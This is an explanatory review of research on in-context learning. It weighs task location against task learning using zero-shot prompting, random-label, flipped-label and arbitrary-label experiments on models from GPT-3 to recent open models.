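# Is in-context learning task learning or task location? The behavioural evidence

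## The question, and the evidence from prompts without examples

In-context learning occurs when a language model improves at a task because of material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The term became common in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, and researchers have argued ever since about whether "learning" is the right word.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before. Its weights, the numbers that determine those predictions, are set in pretraining, when developers run the network over an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Afterwards, a user supplies a prompt and the model continues it. To find out whether a film review is favourable, the user could write an instruction, "Is this review positive or negative?", followed by the review. This is zero-shot prompting. Or the user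 could write two solved cases, "A delight from start to finish: positive" and "I left after an hour: negative", followed by the new review without a label. Each solved case, an input with its label, is a demonstration, and prompting with a small number of them is few-shot prompting. Few-shot prompts often get better answers than zero-shot prompts, and there are two explanations for this.

One possibility is task location. Pretraining included many reviews, along with the words people use to sum them up, so the model could already sort reviews by sentiment. A bare review could be followed by a reply, a star rating or another review, and the demonstrations show that a sentiment label should come next. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls this idea task recognition and defines it in terms experimenters can use, as the ability to recover the task from the inputs and the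 labels taken separately, without being told which label goes with which input.

The other explanation is task learning, in which the model learns from the demonstrations a link between inputs and labels that it did not already have. For example, if "positive" in the prompt meant that a review had an even number of words, the model could learn this only from how the demonstrations paired reviews with labels.

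Both explanations can hold for one model. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) treats them as two abilities and finds that they compete during pretraining. The answer also depends on what "learn" means. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a strict sense, capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels in the demonstrations, from a broad sense that includes adapting to the format and to the kinds of input and label shown. Few-shot prompting plainly teaches the model something in the broad sense, so the dispute is about the strict one.

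### What the GPT-3 paper claimed

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They tested it on more than two dozen datasets with no demonstrations, one demonstration, or as many as the prompt would hold, typically 10 to 100. On most tasks the score rose with the number of demonstrations, and larger models often gained more from them. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. The last score beat those of models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) for such questions and that, like GPT-3, had no documents to consult. This was a considerable result, whatever its explanation, because fine-tuning normally took thousands of examples for every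 new task.

The title described it as learning, and many readers took that literally. A Stanford AI Lab blog post introduces in-context learning as a way to have language models "learn tasks given only a few examples", and *When Context Sticks* (2026) still defines it in nearly the same words. De Wynter (2025) observes in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that results of this kind led to claims that models can learn unseen tasks from a few examples in the prompt. The New York Times also used the word in the title of *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020), though the learning described in the article's opening is the months of pretraining on books and Wikipedia.

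Some descriptions of in-context learning blur the distinction between learning a task and locating one. A summary in the forum post *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019* says the model uses its examples to "learn what task is supposed to be performed", which describes task location even though it uses the word "learn". The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says in consecutive sentences that models learn to solve new problems from demonstrations and that demonstrations activate knowledge from pretraining. Another textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), gives only the second explanation.

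Brown and colleagues left the question open. They called their approach meta-learning, with pretraining as a slow outer loop that builds skills and reading a prompt as a fast inner loop that uses them. In a footnote, they wrote that the term should "remain agnostic" on whether the model "learns new tasks from scratch at inference time" or recognises patterns from its training. In the limitations section, they described a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training text contained demonstrations just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill from nothing. They thought GPT-3's position might vary from task to task. In their view, translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining", while unscrambling words and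 using invented ones seemed especially likely to be learned from nothing.

The best evidence in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" that GPT-3 learns tasks from its prompt came from word puzzles. In one, the letters of a word were rotated ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably"), and GPT-3 recovered 3.7% of the words with no demonstrations, 21.7% with one and 37.9% with a hundred. In another, which put a random symbol between each pair of letters, the scores were 8.3%, 45.4% and 67.2%. Because GPT-3 could rarely solve the puzzles without demonstrations, and such puzzles are unlikely to appear in ordinary text, the paper concludes, though not with certainty, that the model really does appear to learn them from the prompt. However, even with a hundred demonstrations, GPT-3 restored fewer than 1% of words spelled backwards. Part of the difficulty may be that the model receives text in multi-letter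 chunks, which makes it awkward to work on single letters.

Other results in the paper look much more like location. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 14.4% with no demonstrations to 41.5% with 64. Those demonstrations answer other questions, so they can hardly contain the facts needed for the next one. Brown and colleagues suggested that the model was adapting to an unfamiliar style of question or answer. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, but an ordinary language model has no way to tell that exactly one word should follow. Demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank format raised accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%. A single demonstration lowered it to 72.5%, which Brown and colleagues thought might be because the models need several examples to recognise the pattern.

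### A few sentence pairs cannot teach French

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) disputed the claim in the GPT-3 paper's title that language models are few-shot learners. They coined the phrase "task location", and translation is their main case for it. A handful of French sentences with English versions contains almost none of the vocabulary and grammar of either language, so a model that translates well after reading them must be using what it learned in pretraining. The sentence pairs can show the model that translation is wanted, and in what layout. The GPT-3 paper's own results support this argument. One sentence pair raised the full model's French-to-English score from 21.2 to 33.7, a larger gain than the French in a single pair could explain.

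If this is right, a prompt that identifies the task equally clearly without demonstrations should do about as well. Reynolds and McDonell tested this on French-to-English translation, using sentences from a standard 2014 test set and scoring the output with BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a human one. BLEU calculates the share of the machine's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in the human version. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the output is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better, but a good translation loses points if it uses different words from the human one.

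They tested Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller models that OpenAI offered to outside users, with three kinds of prompt. One followed OpenAI's own format. The "simple colon" prompt was "French:" and the sentence, then "English:" on a new line. The "master translator" prompt was a short narrative in which a masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase.

| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
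|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, as Brown and colleagues reported it | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, as Reynolds and McDonell reproduced it | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the reproduction of OpenAI's prompt scored 18.7 with no demonstrations and 27.9 with ten, a gain of 9.2 points. The simple colon prompt scored 33.3 with no demonstrations, so rewording alone added 14.6 points. Adding ten demonstrations to the colon prompt raised its score by only 0.1 points. Such a small gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was learning to translate from its prompt.

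Adding one demonstration lowered the colon prompt's score from 33.3 to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell examined the output and found that the model was carrying the example's meaning into its answer, as if the two French sentences belonged to one story. The score recovered with ten unrelated sentences.

The format of OpenAI's zero-shot prompt may be one reason it did so badly. Brown and colleagues phrased the zero-shot request as a question asking for the translation, but with demonstrations they wrote the sentence, an equals sign and the translation, so their comparison changed the layout as well as the number of examples. Reynolds and McDonell also noticed that the zero-shot failures were often total. Instead of translating, the model would continue with another French sentence or print a row of blanks, as on a worksheet. A score averaged over the whole test set counts these cases along with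 bad translations, so it understates how well the model translates when it does translate.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment is small. The colon prompt beat ten demonstrations only on Curie. On Babbage it scored 23.5 to the demonstrations' 25.1, though the master translator prompt did beat them. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the two models, so matching them to the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions in the GPT-3 paper was an inference.

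The baseline is a bigger worry. Reynolds and McDonell could not test a prompt with 64 demonstrations because of limits on OpenAI's service. They did rerun the one-demonstration prompt, which scored 24.1 on Curie, where OpenAI had reported 31.4. They attribute such gaps to later changes in the service or to settings they did not know. Either way, they compared their own prompt with a weakened baseline. Their prompt's score of 33.3 is only slightly above OpenAI's published figure for one demonstration, and five points below the 38.3 published for 64.

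Those five points have no agreed explanation. The extra demonstrations may only have made the model stray from the task less often, or they may have conveyed something about how the test set's translators wrote. Reynolds and McDonell proposed dropping the cases where the model attempted no translation, to see whether the zero-shot and 64-shot scores converge. They predicted that the scores would converge but did not run the test. They also reported, without giving figures, that small format changes improved most of the worst zero-shot prompts in the GPT-3 paper, especially those for question answering.

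The choice of translation also limits the result, because Brown and colleagues had already conceded that the model learned to translate in pretraining. A strong zero-shot score shows that the model could do this task before it saw any demonstrations, but not that models never learn from demonstrations. The experiment did not include the word puzzles, where the claim of learning was most serious.

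But it weakens one of the two arguments for that claim. Curie's zero-shot score was 18.7 or 33.3 depending on a few words of layout, so a low zero-shot score is poor evidence that a model lacks a skill. GPT-3 might have failed to unscramble words without examples partly because of the prompt. The other argument, that the puzzles are too artificial to have been in the training text, needs a different kind of test.

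Reynolds and McDonell concluded that GPT-3 is "often not actually learning the task" from its examples, and that the examples' "primary function" is task location. The word "often" allows for exceptions such as the puzzles, so readers who cite the paper as proof that in-context learning is never learning misstate its claim.

Min and colleagues found that random labels in the demonstrations barely lower the score. They agree with Reynolds and McDonell about task location but object to the inference that demonstrations are therefore unnecessary, calling them "the most unambiguous and the easiest way" to get a model to perform a task. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Reynolds and McDonell accept that examples suit some tasks best, such as those that need a custom format. They also argue that long few-shot prompts work because, after many instances of a pattern, hardly anything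 but another instance could plausibly follow. Their own zero-shot prompts took skill to write, too. It isn't obvious in advance that a prompt using "French:" and "English:" will beat a plainly worded question by more than fourteen points.

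## Evidence from random labels

A zero-shot prompt can show what a model can do without demonstrations, but not how it uses them. A more direct test keeps the demonstrations but randomises their labels. For each film review in the prompt, an experimenter tosses a coin to choose the label "positive" or "negative", so "A delight from start to finish" may be labelled "negative". The reviews, the two possible labels and the layout stay the same, but the demonstrations no longer show which label fits which kind of review. If the model learns that link from the demonstrations, random labels should make its answers much less accurate, but if the demonstrations only help it locate a task it has already learned, they should do little harm.

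### Twenty-six datasets with scrambled labels

Min and colleagues ran this test on 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice datasets. The classification tasks included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, with either correct labels or labels picked at random with equal probability. They scored multiple choice by accuracy and classification by macro-F1, which averages scores across labels, giving rare and common labels equal weight.

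They counted 12 models, but these were six models, each used for both direct and channel prediction. The smallest was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, and the largest was GPT-3. In both methods, the demonstrations come first in the prompt. In direct prediction, the new input x follows them, and the answer is the label y that is most probable as the next piece of text, which is the y with the highest P(y | x). In channel prediction, each demonstration puts the label before the input. The experimenter then tries each possible label in turn in front of the new input and chooses the one that makes that input most probable, which is the y with the highest P(x | y).

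Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Part of this loss came from changing how often each label appeared. When Min and colleagues drew the random labels in proportion to their real frequencies, the loss for GPT-J (a model with 6 billion weights) under channel prediction shrank from 5.0 points to 3.5. Oddly, the losses were smallest, at 0.1 to 0.9 points, in MetaICL, the only model trained specifically to use demonstrations. MetaICL is a version of GPT-2 Large that had extra training on many tasks laid out as demonstrations.

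The number of demonstrations also mattered less than one would expect if the model were learning the task from them. Adding more than eight hardly raised the score, whether the labels were correct or random. Min and colleagues suggested that a few demonstrations are enough to convey the layout and the kinds of input and label, and that having many helps mainly with learning the link between input and label.

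### What the demonstrations supply

If the pairing contributes so little, something else in the demonstrations must be helping. Min and colleagues looked for it by removing other features of the demonstrations and testing GPT-J and MetaICL on nine of the datasets.

They first replaced the inputs with random sentences from a news corpus, keeping the real label set. This lowered the score by 3 to 16 points compared with random labels on genuine inputs, except for MetaICL under direct prediction. So demonstrations help more when their inputs resemble those the model will have to judge. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found a related effect in newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.5. They edited film reviews in the prompt, for instance changing "I can say" to "I can't say" before praise, and corrected the labels to match. Although every demonstration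 was still correct, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the zero-shot score.

Min and colleagues then kept the real inputs and replaced the label set with random English words, such as "unanimity" and "wave". Direct prediction lost 5 to 16 points, but channel prediction lost at most 2. Their explanation is that a direct model has to produce the label, so showing it the possible labels helps, whereas a channel model is given the label.

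Finally, they broke the format by listing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs. The results were close to those with no demonstrations, or worse. By contrast, MetaICL under direct prediction kept 95% of its gain in classification when the prompt paired random news sentences with random labels. Those demonstrations were accurate only about the task's layout and its possible answers.

Min and colleagues took their findings to suggest that models "do not learn new tasks at test time" in the strict sense of learning, but concluded that models do learn in the broad sense, which includes adapting to the format. They also noted that attaching random labels to unlabelled inputs gives nearly the few-shot score, so ordinary zero-shot tests underestimate what a model can do without labelled data. This fits Reynolds and McDonell's case for task location.

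### Averages, and labels that are all wrong

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) objected in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that averages over many datasets hide large differences between them. They reported that GPT-J's accuracy on one hate-speech dataset was as much as 80 points higher with all-correct labels than with all-wrong labels.

Making every label wrong is a different test from Min and colleagues' main comparison, which used random labels. In a two-way task, random labels leave about half the demonstrations correct, so the prompt supports neither the true rule nor its reverse. If every label is wrong, the prompt consistently supports the reverse rule, and a model that learned it would score below chance. With three or more labels, there is more than one way to make every label wrong. Min and colleagues picked one of the wrong labels at random each time, while *Semantic Anchors in In-Context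 Learning* (2025) rotates the labels by a fixed rule ("entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction"), which leaves a pattern to learn.

Min and colleagues had tried all-wrong labels on their nine datasets. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice, and GPT-J kept 97% of its gain in multiple choice. But GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification, so the original results already showed signs of the disagreement.

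Yoo and colleagues tested models on 17 classification datasets, using direct prediction and measuring accuracy. Their findings for two datasets, on GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, show how much the results depend on the model and task. "Shuffled" means that they reassigned the correct labels among the same demonstrations, which breaks the pairing of inputs and labels but keeps each label's frequency.

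| Accuracy (%) | No demonstrations | All correct | Random | Shuffled | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), GPT-J | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 49.4 |
| Film reviews (SST-2), GPT-NeoX | 74.5 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 70.7 |
| Hate speech, GPT-J | 89.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 87.7 | 14.0 |
| Hate speech, GPT-NeoX | 89.5 | 85.0 | 71.3 | 89.5 | 13.2 |

The hate-speech result is less persuasive than it first appears. Averaged over five runs, GPT-J's gap between all-correct and all-wrong labels is 66.5 points, but the model did best with no demonstrations, when its scores matched those of a classifier that always gives the most common label. It also did better with shuffled labels than with correct ones, so the all-wrong prompts probably hurt it because they were full of rare labels, not because they broke the pairing between inputs and labels. Yoo and colleagues suspected this and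 reran several imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. GPT-J's accuracy still fell by about 0.31 points for every percentage point of labels made wrong, or about 31 points from all correct to all wrong.

The film reviews are better evidence for their claim, since the two labels are about equally common. With random labels, GPT-J's score fell from 90.3% to almost chance level. But GPT-NeoX lost only 3.4 points on the same dataset, a small drop like those Min and colleagues reported.

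To compare such cases, Yoo and colleagues defined a ratio, where "gold" is the score with correct labels:

(gold − random) / (gold − zero-shot)

Suppose a model scores 80 with correct labels, 70 with random labels and 50 with no demonstrations. Correctly labelled demonstrations add 30 points and random labels lose 10 of those, so the ratio of loss to gain is 10/30, meaning a third of the benefit depends on the labels being right. For film reviews the ratio is about 0.24 on GPT-NeoX. On GPT-J it is 2.5, because switching to random labels lowered the score by more than correctly labelled demonstrations had raised it. Yoo and colleagues would record this as 1, since they limit the ratio to between 0 and 1.

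The ratio is meaningful only where demonstrations help. For hate speech on GPT-J, the denominator is negative, so the limit sets the ratio to 0, even though random labels lower performance by 16 points.

### Confidence as well as accuracy

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test on nine classification tasks, with models from the LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon families. They measured the effect at every prompt length, from no demonstrations to as many as fit in the model's context window. This took no more computation than a single test, because a language model computes a prediction at every position in its prompt. For example, its prediction of the tenth demonstration's label serves as a test with nine demonstrations. They averaged the results over 500 random sets of demonstrations.

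Besides accuracy, they recorded the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Accuracy depends only on which label has the highest probability, so it can stay the same while the probability of the right answer falls sharply. On SST-2, random labels lowered LLaMa-2-70B's average log likelihood by 0.51 at the longest prompts. If the logarithms are natural, that multiplies the typical probability of the right answer by about 0.6, equivalent to a drop from 95% to 57%.

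With random labels, LLaMa-2-70B's log likelihood fell on all nine tasks, by between 0.04 and 0.80. Smaller models could not beat guessing on some tasks even with correct labels, but where they could, random labels almost always made them worse too. This often didn't show up in accuracy; on SST-2, for example, the only Falcon model that lost much accuracy was the one with 40 billion weights. The LLaMa models lost accuracy more often and sometimes fell close to guessing.

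These results rule out the idea that models ignore the pairing. They don't show that a model can learn a link it lacked, since it might simply become less confident in what it had already learned when the prompt keeps contradicting it. The same experiment also showed signs of task location. The log likelihood of the small Falcon models on SST-2 improved at some prompt lengths even though the labels were random, which Kossen and colleagues attribute to the models recognising the task.

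They gave four reasons for reaching a different conclusion from Min and colleagues:

1. Min and colleagues did not measure probabilities, which react more to random labels than accuracy does.
2. They used 16 demonstrations, and the harm from random labels grows as the prompt gets longer.
3. Only one of their models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more, as *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* also found.
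4. On some tasks their models may have been close to guessing, which leaves little for random labels to spoil.

The point about guessing is the best supported. Min and colleagues reported that three of their models, under direct prediction, were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets, and Yoo and colleagues found that wrong labels did the least damage on tasks the models could barely do. The point about prompt length needs qualifying, because Min and colleagues did vary the number of demonstrations and found a consistently small loss, though only with two models of 6 billion weights or fewer. Probabilities can't be the whole explanation, since Yoo and colleagues found large losses in plain accuracy.

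### Newer models

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports replicating Min and colleagues' result on Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights, but some of its figures look more like a counterexample. In one task, the model had to match a description to "dog", "cat", "bird" or "fish" after eight demonstrations. Three models scored 78% to 92% with correct labels and 45% to 73% with random ones. Random labels are a harsher test here than in a two-way task, because with four options only about a quarter of them are correct. When all eight demonstrations had the same label, accuracy on the other animals dropped to zero. Liu attributes this to the models treating the labels they have seen as the complete list of possible answers, which agrees with Min and colleagues that the label set is important.

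*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) applies the test to two models that take sound as input, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, by giving each recording the label of another. The models kept to the required format as well as before and recognised speakers' emotions about equally well, but they transcribed speech noticeably worse. The transcription result counts against a guess by Min and colleagues, who had tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, that correct outputs might be unnecessary in open-ended tasks as well.

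### What "labels do not matter" gets wrong

Min and colleagues found that, on average, it mattered little whether each label was right for its input, although GPT-J scored nearly 14 points lower with random labels on a dataset of financial news. This does not mean that labels don't matter, because removing them eliminated the benefit of the demonstrations, and replacing them with unrelated words clearly lowered the scores under direct prediction.

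In a reply to reviewers, Min and colleagues also wrote that they expected the finding to hold only where pretraining had already given the model some notion of how inputs relate to labels. For problems outside the pretraining data, they suggested collecting labelled examples and fine-tuning. Their 26 datasets consist of established language tasks, on which a model can do well without learning anything from how the prompt pairs inputs with labels. A good score with random labels therefore shows that the model did not need to learn the task from its prompt, but it doesn't show that the model was unable to do so.

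## Evidence from flipped and arbitrary labels

Flipping the labels or replacing them with arbitrary words makes a sharper test than randomising them, because the demonstrations still follow a consistent rule. With flipped labels, every favourable review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". This rule contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, so an answer can agree with only one of the two. With arbitrary labels, favourable reviews might be labelled "foo" and unfavourable ones "bar". These words give no clue to the mapping, so only the demonstrations show which label goes with praise.

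Experimenters usually score the flipped test against the true labels, so a low score is the sign of learning. Suppose a model gets 90% with correct labels. If flipping the labels has no effect, it will still get 90%. If the flipped demonstrations only make its answers more random, its score will fall towards 50%, which is what guessing between two labels would give. It will score below 50% only if it gives the reversed answer more often than the true one, and it would score 10% if it reversed every answer. This reasoning requires that there are only two labels, so that every wrong answer is the one the flipped rule requires, and that the two are about equally common. If 70% of the test cases are "negative", a model that always answers "positive" scores 30% without having learned anything.

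### Flipped labels in five model families

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran both tests on seven datasets with five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 for a task with two classes. For the flipped test, they left out one dataset, which has six classes, and raised the share of flipped labels in steps from none to all.

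When every label in the demonstrations was flipped, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% against the original labels. It gave the flipped answer 77.5% of the time, so it came close to reversing all its answers, which would have put its accuracy at 9.7%. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while smaller models changed little and often stayed above chance. The simplest version of task location can't explain a score of 22.5%, because it holds that the demonstrations identify ordinary sentiment classification and the model then applies what it already knows.

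Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Its accuracy never fell below guessing, even with every label flipped, so it kept using labels like "positive" in their usual sense. With arbitrary labels like "foo", however, it did better than PaLM. The 8-billion-weight version gained 9.6 points and nearly caught up with the 62-billion-weight PaLM. A model can therefore fail the flipped-label test because it relies too heavily on the usual meanings of the labels, even if it can learn what a new label means from its prompt.

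*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports this reading. It describes models fine-tuned on demonstrations with arbitrary labels. These models followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned models did, and on average about as well as or better than models with only pretraining, even though the fine-tuning included no flipped labels.

### Does it take a large model?

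Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can follow flipped labels, but their treatment of GPT-3 weakens this claim. With flipped labels, the accuracy of even the 175-billion-parameter version fell only to about the level of guessing, and they counted it as a "small" model because it behaved like the small ones. If models are classed as small by their behaviour, no result could disprove the claim that small models don't follow flipped labels. Wei and colleagues also had to assume the size order of the InstructGPT and Codex models, because OpenAI had not published their sizes.

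PaLM gives a cleaner comparison because its three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, had the same training data and procedure. The effect of flipping the labels grew with size. This is good evidence that size matters within a family, but it doesn't establish a threshold for other families.

Kossen and colleagues disputed the claim. They scored their models against the flipped labels, so high accuracy meant following the flip. Accuracy rose well above guessing, and they reported the same pattern across their models, which had at least 7 billion weights. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) covers smaller models and includes designs other than the transformer, the standard design for language models. Even two models with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights gained from flipped demonstrations.

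But Kossen and colleagues also found that, with flipped labels, entropy levelled off above its value for normal labels, and they saw no sign that more demonstrations would close the gap. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one label and high when it spreads the probability out. At the longest prompts, the gap on film reviews was 0.52 for the 7-billion-weight LLaMa-2 and 0.17 for the 70-billion one. (With two labels, entropy in natural logarithms cannot exceed 0.69.) On news topics, though, the gap grew with model size, from 0.75 to 1.00. Telling the models in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped at first, but the benefit disappeared as the number of demonstrations grew. Kossen and colleagues concluded that demonstrations cannot fully overcome what a model learns in pretraining.

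The order of the demonstrations also mattered. When Kossen and colleagues switched between normal and flipped labels halfway through a prompt, in either direction, the models ended up favouring the rule they had seen last, even though they had seen equal numbers of examples of both. Liu found an extreme case in which a single corrective demonstration, placed after seven with the same misleading label, raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. The same demonstration had no effect when placed first. An ideal learner would give a demonstration equal weight in either position.

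A score near 50% is easy to misread as indifference to the labels. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows what can lie behind it, in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The experiment used labels such as "animal" and "food", once in their normal roles and once exchanged, and measured the margin by which the model favoured the label that the demonstrations called for, as a difference in log probability. Call the push from the demonstrations R and the push from the words' usual meaning P. With normal labels the two add up, and with exchanged labels they oppose each other:

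normal margin = R + P

exchanged margin = R − P

R is half the sum of the margins, and P is half the difference. R was about 2.7 to 2.9 and P about 2.2 to 2.7, so they nearly cancelled out when the labels were exchanged. These models were responding strongly to the demonstrations, but accuracy on the flipped test would barely have shown it.

### An override rate that can only be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* comes to the opposite conclusion about small models. It covers eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, and reports that their "semantic override rate" under flipped labels was exactly zero throughout. But the rate would be zero for a model of any size, because the formula counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which always differ.

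The accuracy figures in the same paper are informative, however. These are for film reviews, scored against the true labels:

| Accuracy (%) on SST-2 | No demonstrations | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5 | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
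| Gemma 3 1B | 48.9 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.1 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

After only eight flipped demonstrations, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the flipped answer 62.6% of the time, and its score was still falling steeply. This happened even though the prompt began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which favours the labels' usual meaning. The instruction-tuned version followed the flipped labels less often, as Flan-PaLM had. Size explains little here, since the Gemma model with 4 billion weights followed them less often than both the smaller and the larger Gemma models.

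Demonstrations with wrong labels both helped and hurt the smallest Gemma model. Without demonstrations, it did no better than guessing. One demonstration with the wrong label raised its accuracy to 84.0%, presumably because even a wrong label showed what sort of answer to give. Adding seven more wrongly labelled demonstrations lowered its accuracy to 66.9%.

Some low scores in the paper are not a sign of learning. On one paraphrase dataset, Llama 3.2 3B scored 34.8% with eight flipped demonstrations, but only 42.9% with eight correct ones.

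### Arbitrary labels

Arbitrary labels test learning without the conflict that flipped labels create. When Wei and colleagues replaced the usual labels with "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. Large models also gained more from extra demonstrations. The model size needed to learn the labels depended on the task. On film reviews, even small models beat guessing. In deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did about as well as guessing, and only the 540-billion-weight model did well. In detecting hate speech, PaLM's accuracy jumped at a smaller size, between 8 and 62 billion weights.

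They also tried a task with almost no language in it. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers, and the label depended on which side of a hidden threshold the list fell. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones beat it by no more than 9.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* uses arbitrary labels to separate task location from task learning. Its experiments cover 16 classification datasets and models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. They compare three conditions:

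- "Gold" prompts have correct labels in ordinary words, so both location and learning can help.
- "Random" prompts draw the ordinary labels by chance, and the score is meant to measure location alone.
- "Abstract" prompts replace the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and remove all wording that describes the task, so that the score measures learning.

The researchers found that models tend to associate even "0" with "negative" from their training, so they reassigned the symbols to classes at random for every prompt.

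Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and demonstrations increased. With eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above guessing. Accuracy with abstract labels started lower and rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. Small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations, but with 16 of them the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with gold ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but it remained less accurate with abstract labels than with gold ones. Accuracy with abstract labels rose more steeply for sentiment than for the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

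This is the best evidence that the two abilities develop differently, but the measures are imperfect. The abstract prompts lack both the task wording and the familiar labels, so their score reflects the loss of both. The flat line for random labels is also ambiguous. Kossen and colleagues found that random labels hurt performance more in larger models and longer prompts, which could hide an improvement in task location.

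The GPT-3 result also clarifies the dispute about size. The version that Wei and colleagues called small, because flipped labels could not push its accuracy below chance, learned abstract labels well. In Wei and colleagues' own experiments, too, models almost always did better with arbitrary labels than with flipped ones. Kossen and colleagues likewise found that models learned normal labels fastest, then arbitrary ones, then flipped ones. Swapping which of "A" and "B" stood for positive and which for negative made no difference, which suggests that the models had no preference about the letters' meanings to overcome.

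Models can adopt arbitrary labels without learning what they stand for. Liu gave models descriptions of animals with labels drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb" in no consistent pattern, so there was no rule to learn. The models still put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the sensible answer. An arbitrary-label test is therefore evidence of learning only if the model picks the right label more often than chance.

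### Newer models

No flipped-label test of the leading text models of late 2026 appears to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), which tests four models that take images as well as text, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the images had arbitrary labels, all four models improved with more demonstrations, reaching 50% to 89% accuracy with eight. But demonstrations made Sonnet 4.5 less accurate on a task it could already do. On a set of photographs with ordinary labels, its accuracy fell from 88% with no demonstrations to 12% with four, then partly recovered as more were added.

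Models still struggle with flipped labels on some reasoning tasks. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to judge whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, answering "no" when it does and "yes" when it doesn't. The model did very poorly with demonstrations alone and much better after fine-tuning.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave 17 models a puzzle that distinguishes copying a demonstration from applying a rule. The prompt introduces made-up endings: "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". It shows that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", then asks for "big many wug". Applying the rules gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so the model cannot have memorised them.

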